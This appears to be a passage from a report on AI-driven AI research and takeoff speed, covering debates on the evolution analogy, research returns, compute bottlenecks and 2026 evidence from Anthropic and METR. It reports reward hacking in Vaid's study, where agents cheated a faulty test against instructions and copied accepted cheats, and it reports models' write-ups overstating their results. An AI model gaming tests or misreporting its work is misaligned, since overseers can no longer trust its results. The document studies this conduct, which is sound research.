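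Ngo called a change "simple" if moderately strong selection for culture could produce it in perhaps 100,000 years, which is still about 4,000 generations of 25 years. He also imagined people breeding monkeys for signs of progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano expected that the monkeys would improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting something similar to the human case.

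The models of culture don't settle this question. The adaptive valley is a reason to answer yes, because it could have kept evolution from reaching a simple and useful change. But in the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, better copying was not enough by itself, so Ngo's estimate of 50% seems about right.

Ngo's main example for the question about developers was neural networks, which many AI researchers neglected for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* pointed out their limits. If compute keeps growing while everyone overlooks a good idea, the idea may have a much larger effect when somebody tries it. This happens when ideas and compute are complements, so that a better idea makes each extra computer more useful. If they are substitutes, growing compute makes up for the missing idea and smooths progress.

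Developers also leave most of the detailed design to an automatic training process whose results they don't fully understand. They train for what they can measure and hope that broader abilities follow. In that respect they may be more like natural selection than like engineers designing a bridge. A critic replied that how well developers search matters less than what they search for. Even clumsy developers keep the systems that turn out to be useful, whereas natural selection didn't favor animals for the chance that their descendants would do science.

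Another reader multiplied Ngo's numbers, which assumes that the two answers are independent, and got a 15% chance that both were yes. That implies an 85% chance that Christiano's objection fails. Yet Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explained that each further layer of argument makes it more likely that he asked the wrong question. His caution is sensible, because refuting Christiano's explanation of the human jump would not prove that AI will make a similar jump.

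### Pope on learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope attacked the analogy more directly in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), part of an essay that won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. In most species, Pope wrote, what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Humans pass on some of their learning to the next generation through culture. Pope thinks this difference explains the whole jump in human capabilities.

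His figures show how large he thinks the waste was. If a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, it makes

$$2 \times 20 \times 31.6 \text{ million} \approx 1.26 \text{ billion updates}$$

per generation, which Pope gives as about 1.2 billion. Natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, that still leaves about 126,000 updates, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

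The multiplication is right, but the result depends on a guess about how much survives. If one part in 25 million survived, the answer would be 50. Pope also assumes that one update in one brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which tests the genes of a whole population. But most of a child's updates go into learning what every other child also learns, such as walking, and add nothing new to culture.

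Perreault's factor of about 50 measures change in the sizes of artefacts and animals' bodies, not how much knowledge went into that change. Pope's figure is closer to an estimate of how much learning could become available to culture. The slow progress of stone tools suggests that people used very little of that potential for a long time.

Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste, because developers use most of their compute on a few large models. To match evolution's waste, they would have to train a model for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the starting conditions and begin again. Developers do usually train a new model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more compute than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only 11% as much as the newest, so developers would gain little even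 if they could reuse all of that work perfectly.

Pope accepts that AI takeoff could still be fast, since AI systems might do AI research or gather and refine their own training data. He claims that people should judge these possibilities from evidence about AI, because human evolution gives no extra reason to expect them to cause a jump.

### How much evidence is one jump?

Pope put this claim in terms of probability when he answered the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's critique, *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that some general feature of search processes causes sudden jumps, in AI as well as in evolution, and let $J$ be the human jump. Bayes' rule gives

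$$\frac{P(G \mid J)}{P(\text{not } G \mid J)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(J \mid G)}{P(J \mid \text{not } G)}.$$

Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief in $G$ and thinks $G$ would make the human jump certain. If the jump had only a 10% chance without $G$, seeing it should raise the belief to 71%. Pope thinks the end of the waste made the jump almost certain with or without $G$. If so, the belief should stay at about 20%. If the same person gives Pope's explanation a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise keeps the 10% figure, the belief should rise to 31%.

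Mowshowitz objected that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to develop, people would surely take that as evidence for a gradual AI takeoff. The faster history we had must then be evidence for a sudden one. This reasoning is sound, but Pope replied that such a slow world is almost impossible, which means that the jump was nearly certain. Their disagreement therefore depends on how well Pope's explanation accounts for what happened.

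Jan Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, argued that the ability to pass on learning is a poor explanation for humanity's abrupt rise. Animals pass on learning too, through imitation, parental teaching and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another monkey do the same thing. If passing on more learning had such enormous benefits, it is odd that animals evolved so much of what it requires without gaining those benefits.

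Kulveit illustrated another possibility with an imaginary 128-bit spell that would give our ancestors a 50% fitness advantage if they repeated it. They might have been easily able to pass it on for a million years, but gained nothing until somebody discovered it. The real equivalent of the spell may have been symbolic language, fire or a new form of cooperation. Such a discovery could be much more sudden than a gradual improvement in copying, and we don't know enough to rule it out.

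Pope was wrong to say that animals lose everything, but much of his argument still holds if we distinguish keeping a habit from improving one. Nearly all the improvements that individual animals discover may still be lost when they die. Kulveit is right that this doesn't explain why humans escaped the problem, so Pope's explanation deserves a good deal of confidence but nowhere near certainty. At that level of confidence, on the invented numbers above, the human jump would be weak evidence for a general tendency to jump.

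### What AI systems keep from what they learn

Pope's description of AI training leaves out what happens afterwards. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new chat, where the model no longer knows it, although a person would remember. People have enormous numbers of conversations with AI models, and if a model's weights stay the same, whatever it works out in one conversation is lost in the next. That looks rather like the waste that Pope thought AI lacked.

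Steven Byrnes developed this reply in January 2025, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Byrnes said that progress needs new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and an open-ended way to build on them. These are essentially Campbell's variation, selection and retention. Pope had concentrated on how much information humans and language models can take in and pass on, and said too little about selecting and building on it. Byrnes gave the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense and keep them.

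Byrnes thought the public models at the time did not do all of this to any significant degree. A person who discovers a mistake can drop the false belief for good, and scientists can leave it out of the next textbook. A model could keep such a correction only within its current context, unless developers included it in later training. Byrnes expected a future advance to remove this limit in every field.

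The loss is not complete, however. AI systems can store what they find outside the model, as people store knowledge outside their genes. Karpathy's autoresearch agent kept its 20 improvements in the training code, where the next experiment could build on them. Developers can also train new models on what earlier ones produced. And models probably work out many of the same things in separate conversations, just as young animals learn mostly the same things in every generation, so saving all of it would add less than you would expect from the number of conversations. Partial retention makes a gradual change more likely, though a much better method of retention could still make a lot of unused learning available at once.

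Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers another comparison. In it, a designer called Ev makes humans 100,000 years ago, with brains like ours, and leaves them alone until today. Ev would be surprised to find aircraft, birth control and video games, none of which required a new brain design. These surprises come from letting people build on their own discoveries for about 4,000 generations without supervision. *A lens on the sharp left turn*, a later restatement, takes this to mean that the important question is how long an AI can keep learning before anyone checks on it.

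This version of the argument no longer depends on a small change to the brain, so it avoids most of the problems that chimpanzees pose for the original. The transition it implies is also less abrupt. Byrnes would bet on one "more gradual than literally a single run" of training, perhaps lasting a couple of years. One commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* expected even smoother progress, because developers gain experience from each generation of models and can correct problems before the next. Byrnes replied that this amounts to expecting no sharp turn because there has not been one yet, though he admitted he was being uncharitable. The commenter had made an exception for AI systems that improve themselves, especially without a human involved, and thought such systems could undermine the whole argument for smooth progress.

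## What sets the speed of AI-driven research

If AI systems learn to build on their own discoveries, as Byrnes expects, they will still have to test them. In AI research, a test can occupy a large data centre for months. The speed of AI-driven research therefore depends on how long each cycle of discovery and testing takes, and AI shortens some parts of that cycle far more than others.

### From an idea to a trained model

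*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that included staff from leading AI companies, divides AI research into roughly two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI helped most with the engineering. One successful researcher there said that, on well-chosen tasks, a model could do in 30 minutes what would otherwise take hours.

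| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Reading papers, proposing changes, guessing which will work | Choosing a direction for a whole team |
| Code | Writing and debugging | The hardest bugs |
| Experiments | Setting up, watching for crashes, analysing results | Computer time |
| Training runs | Finding faults, making the code more efficient | Computer time, sometimes three months or more |
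| Evaluation | Grading answers, writing new tests | Judging work that has no clear right answer |
| Passing results on | Copying code, notes and whole models | People checking and understanding the results |

AI has begun to help with the scientists' work too. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. Correctly predicting that an idea will fail saves the compute needed to test it, but someone still has to test the promising ideas. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days.

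*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on the final training runs of its models. Suppose a team spends three days planning and coding an experiment, four days running it and one day analysing the results. If AI did the planning, coding and analysis in an hour, the cycle would shrink from eight days to about four, nearly all of it spent running the experiment.

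Long training runs limit how often a new generation of AI can appear. If each generation must design the next and takes three months to train, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly the AI works. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this limit would probably delay very rapid progress rather than prevent it. If a better method made training 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could train a model with 10 times as much effective compute and still finish in a third of the time.

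If the first training run took three months and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 15 months. Real runs can't keep shrinking indefinitely, but they could get much shorter than they are now. Developers choose long runs partly because a finished model stays useful for a while. If it were going to be out of date within weeks, they would have less reason to wait for it. They can also improve an existing model with extra training or better software around it. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

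### When checking is quick

A recent mathematical proof shows how fast AI can work when it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had studied polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial's value varies appreciably, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it, however many inputs there are. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

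*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that the conjecture had been open since 2008. PSI set its research system to work on it using an unreleased Anthropic model, and the system had a complete proof during the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

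People needed longer to absorb the proof. PSI told Aaronson about it several weeks before the announcement, but he wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) that he had not yet understood it. He believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had understood it. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August wrote an explanation for their colleagues. Aaronson also wrote that the endless solutions to old problems tired him, and wondered when people would have time to digest them all. An AI system could build on a certified proof without waiting for people to understand it.

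The three days leave out a lot of earlier human work. Aaronson and Ambainis had stated the problem exactly, and the proof builds on ideas that other mathematicians had published. Still, the system could produce a proof and have it checked without training a new model or asking anyone's opinion.

No program can confirm in this way that a new training method works. The method may speed up a small model but not a large one, or raise test scores without making the model more useful. If each of the 700 five-minute tests that Karpathy's agent ran had lasted a week, running them one after another would have taken more than 13 years.

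Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. They think this could produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then slows again. Some of the easily checked improvements also have limited potential. For example, improving code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

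### How AI systems pass on what they learn

AI's greatest advantage over people may be in passing on knowledge. Every new human researcher needs many years of education, but a developer can duplicate a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The copy is exact, and almost nothing in human culture is passed on that accurately.

There can also be very many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years. Those millions might do the work of far fewer human researchers. If a model had to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, though the number of experts they matched would rise as the software became more efficient.

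Exact copying has the drawback of producing no variation. In Henrich's model of lost skills, progress came from the few learners who happened to do better than the person they copied. Identical models can still try different things, but they are likely to have many of the same ideas. Tadepalli represents duplicated effort with an exponent, $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, doing a hundred times as much research in parallel makes progress only ten times as fast.

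Discoveries that an agent makes after training have to spread in other ways, such as shared code and notes. Developers also often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. The research group Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much compute to train. One round loses little, but if ten models in a row each kept 97% of the previous one's ability and learned nothing else, the last would have about 74% of the original teacher's ability. Distillation spreads existing abilities with little compute, but somebody first has to produce a model that has them, and the 3% figure leaves out the compute used to do that.

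### Fast copying also spreads cheating

AI agents can pick up bad methods from one another as easily as good ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

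When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of all their code, which showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid's agents copied what seemed to succeed, as the people in Thompson's sorting experiment did. But the test that measured the agents' success was broken, and even good copying can't make up for bad selection.

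Catching the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The cheat was nearly always marked as rejected, but its code still showed them a way to pass the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Each network included one planted agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

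The habit did not always last. Within the same conversation, the cheating rate on a new problem was 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Models also differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

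In Vaid's experiments, no honest solution could pass, and in most of them the experimenter planted the first cheat. They therefore show how cheating can spread once it appears, but not how often it would appear in real research. In AI-driven research, a false improvement could get into shared code and distort the results of every later experiment that builds on it. Research teams can guard against this by repeating important tests, but that takes compute and uses up some of the time that fast copying saves.

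### When research keeps getting faster

Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed number of computers. If it doubles the efficiency of its software, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling will probably be harder to achieve, so whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder it is.

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and so two months, after which there are two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months to write them, and progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

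The returns to research, $r$, express the same thing in one number. If software efficiency $A$ doubles $r$ times whenever cumulative research effort $E$ doubles, then

$$A \propto E^{\,r}.$$

For $A$ to double, $E$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to supply it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

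$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
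| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 25 months |

Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. But progress that slows down can still be very fast at first. Even with an $r$ of 0.8, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about two years.

$r$ can't stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do. If it did, the doublings would become so short that efficiency would reach infinity on a definite date, as world population did in von Foerster's formula. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before $r$ falls.

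All of this assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also applies while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or computers.

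They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their rough calculation, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since the first coding agents appeared, though it seems to have risen recently. Both numbers are uncertain, so the gap could be much smaller or larger.

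### Is r above or below 1?

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on work by Epoch AI on image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field, Epoch AI estimated a median $r$ of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

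Eth and Davidson made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. Each year, the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an $r$ of about 4, which they advise treating with particular caution.

They then raised their estimate twice. Better training methods combine with other gains, such as software that lets a model produce answers faster, and this might double $r$. Counting new abilities, and not only old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again. Their best guess was therefore between 1 and 4. But past researchers had a growing supply of computers, so Eth and Davidson lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where compute stays fixed. Chan and colleagues cite later central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three fields of AI, again with large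 uncertainty.

Neither side of the division is easy to measure. Counts of researchers or papers in one field miss ideas that come from another. For instance, language models use residual connections, a technique that came from research on images. Counts of staff at the leading companies leave out academics whose work those companies use.

Estimates of software progress are even less certain. Those that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including margins of error. Epoch AI's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

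A rough calculation shows how much $r$ depends on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. If staff make up a third of research effort and compute makes up the rest, effort has doubled about 1.6 times a year. Tenfold software progress a year is 3.3 doublings, which gives an $r$ of about 2.1. Twofold progress would give 0.6, and fiftyfold progress 3.5. So even if the estimate of effort is exactly right, we can't tell from the data whether $r$ is above or below 1.

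### Would research run out of compute?

A larger problem is that AI can multiply researchers much faster than companies can build data centres. How much the extra researchers would achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. (Tadepalli's $\sigma$ instead measures how easily one research task can stand in for another.) If $\sigma$ is near 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra researchers add nothing without it. If $\sigma$ is well above 1, they can largely make up for missing experiments by thinking harder.

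Suppose compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort at first and labour for one-third. The table shows what happens if AI then supplies 1,000 times as much labour while compute stays the same.

| $\sigma$ | Research output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 126 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, even unlimited AI labour would make research only 1.5 times as fast, less than the doubling that marks the crossover. In that case, AI could do nearly all the thinking in AI research without accounting for most of the progress.

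The feedback loop also weakens. At $\sigma = 1$, each doubling of AI labour raises research output by only 26%, so progress accelerates only if $r$ is above 3. With an $r$ of 2.1, each doubling of efficiency would take about 10% longer than the last, instead of about 30% less time.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is the best-known attempt to measure $\sigma$. It examines how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of compute and researchers. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in its basic model, but $\sigma$ is about 0 in another model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

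The two models lead to different conclusions about the same spending. Compute has become cheaper relative to researchers, and companies have bought so much more of it that it looks like a substitute for researchers. But the largest AI models have grown so quickly that an experiment at close to their size has become more expensive. Companies have kept paying for such experiments rather than relying on more researchers, which makes compute and labour look like complements. Which conclusion is right therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments that large. Whitfill and Wu also had little data on research compute and wages. Cunningham and colleagues, including both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

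Forethought gives several reasons to think smaller experiments would be enough. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers with plenty of time could design experiments more carefully, find bugs before starting and stop each experiment as soon as the result was clear. More efficient software would also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same computers could run more of them. This helps only if experiments grow more slowly than efficiency improves.

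Epoch AI points out that some innovations deliver their full benefit only at a larger scale. In one experiment it describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM when both used a small amount of compute. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. If the same trend holds at the scale of leading models, the total gain from the LSTM to a modern Transformer is more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two innovations.

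If that is right, much of the apparent steady flow of new ideas was a few old ideas becoming more valuable as companies bought more computers. The usual estimates of $r$ would then be too high, since they include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work. Those gains would stop if compute were fixed.

However, the 20,000-fold figure is extrapolated from experiments that used at most about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the models it applies to. The experiments also partly support Forethought's side, because the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible in tiny models. Researchers might find other such designs with little compute by testing each at several small sizes and looking for gains that grow with size. They would still need large computers to get the full benefit, and small tests can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5,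 has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Better data may get around the bottleneck. Epoch AI thinks improvements in training data account for much of recent software progress, and notes that models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. AI systems can write practice problems and check the answers, at least in mathematics and programming. At the 2025 workshop, one employee of a leading company described using AI to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than a person could have built alone. It is less clear whether this works as well for skills that are hard to check.

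After weighing these points, Epoch AI's writer considered a software-driven explosion less likely than before but still possible, and put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at 15%. The scale experiment is a good reason to distrust the higher estimates of $r$, but it is too small to show that progress would stall without more compute.

Companies will also keep adding computers, so AI research would still speed up if $\sigma$ is near 0, but only about as fast as the compute available for experiments grows. More capable AI would earn more money to pay for chips, but factories and data centres take years to build. With $\sigma$ near 0, the handover would be much more gradual than you would expect from the speed of the AI systems.

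## How much of AI progress AI drives in 2026

### What would count as crossover

The crossover comes when AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. Nobody can observe the slower pace directly, because every leading lab uses AI. The ideal experiment would compare the models of two identical labs after a year in which only one lab used AI.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has tried a much smaller version, in which software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. By February 2026, so many developers refused to work without AI that the results had become unreliable. Those who still took part were probably the ones AI helped least. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more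 than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

The share of code that AI writes is much easier to measure than its share of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure of 50% for new code at Google. The two shares differ because writing code is only one part of research. If researchers spend 30% of their time on code and AI writes half of it instantly, the work takes 85% as long. That is a speed-up of 1.18 times, and AI's share of progress is 15%. The true share would be lower if AI wrote only the easy half, and higher if faster coding let researchers try things they would otherwise have skipped.

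Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating wouldn't give AI's share of progress, since one task that AI can't do may hold up all the others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together, such as how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes on capital rather than staff. A company keeping up its pace with half as many researchers would be better evidence of AI's contribution than any count of lines of code.

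### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

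METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. When the team included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. The estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their actual ability, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

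METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be 1.18. AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6 and accounts for 38% of current progress. The table gives AI's share under other estimates.

| Pace compared with before | AI's share if it caused 80% of the acceleration | AI's share if it caused all of it |
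|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 18% | 23% |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 23% | 29% |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 38% | 47% |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 53% | 67% |

By most of these figures, Anthropic is well into the handover, which begins at 10%, but short of the crossover. The shares are slightly too low because they leave out AI's contribution to the old pace. If AI was already making progress 10% faster at that time, the 38% share becomes 43%.

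The 80% figure is the hardest to check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for giving AI so much credit. Anthropic said the details could help other developers. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR was commendably open, but readers still have to trust its judgment on the most important figure.

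### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold close to this report's definition of crossover. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the automation of AI research must be a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, again reported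 no sustained doubling due to AI and described the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has now met both conditions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected when the company decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger the threshold. In a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

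The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless because the margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The wording matters more, because if the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, that could satisfy Anthropic's policy, since AI would be a plausible cause of the doubling, but AI would account for only 40% of total progress.

It also matters which kind of progress we count. Part of a model's improvement comes from larger training runs, and better research doesn't make those grow faster. Cotra therefore estimates that software progress has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. If software supplied half of all progress before the speedup, for example, its pace would have to triple. If AI were responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI would then account for 48% to 53% of software progress. Anthropic may have reached the crossover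 for software but not for AI progress as a whole.

### Why large gains in coding become small gains in progress

Anthropic has also reported an eightfold increase in the code it produces. In July 2026, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa on what this implies for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and a new line of code is as useful as an old one, a standard economic model implies that the increase multiplies total output by $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83. The multiplier is between 2 and 4 under any assumption about how easily extra code can substitute for other work.

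The gain can't be smaller. If the other half of the job were the bottleneck, eight times as much code would hardly help, and researchers would have no reason to produce it. They could at most spend all their time on the other half, which would double the number of projects and so double the code. An eightfold increase means either that they found the extra code worth having or that much of it was worth little.

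Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. One reader of the note said that easier coding let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

Staff estimates are even larger. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12-fold. In an earlier survey reported by the company, staff estimated that a Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. In May, METR raised similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse.

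People also find it hard to separate speed from value. A researcher who makes twenty charts in the time two used to take has worked ten times as fast, but eighteen of those charts may have little value. METR asked about speed and value separately in its own survey, but still considered surveys flawed evidence because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

Researchers could work twelve times as fast while progress only doubles. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress rises only with the square root of labour. To make software progress two to three times as fast, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

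That is close to what the staff report, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. If labour made up only a third of research effort, doubling software progress would take 8 times as much labour and tripling it would take 27. If compute were a strict bottleneck, no amount of labour would be enough. So a real doubling at Anthropic would be evidence against the tightest compute limits, unless its compute for experiments has also started growing faster.

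Studies of ordinary software companies also measure what reaches users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But a useless change can stay in the code if it breaks nothing, and developers can meet a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

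Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Dividing each increase by the new total puts AI's share at up to 64% of coding activity but only 23% of releases. These figures would fit Amdahl's law if coding had taken up about 36% of the work behind a release.

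An AI lab may lose less of the gain from using AI than the maker of a phone app does, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a better training method. But unlike the app maker, it has to wait for experiments.

### Can AI carry out a whole research project?

Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent something useful in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to find a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2%. The models' write-ups overstated both results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task. However, they already knew of the human method, so their scores reflect their ability to use the idea more than their ability to find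 it.

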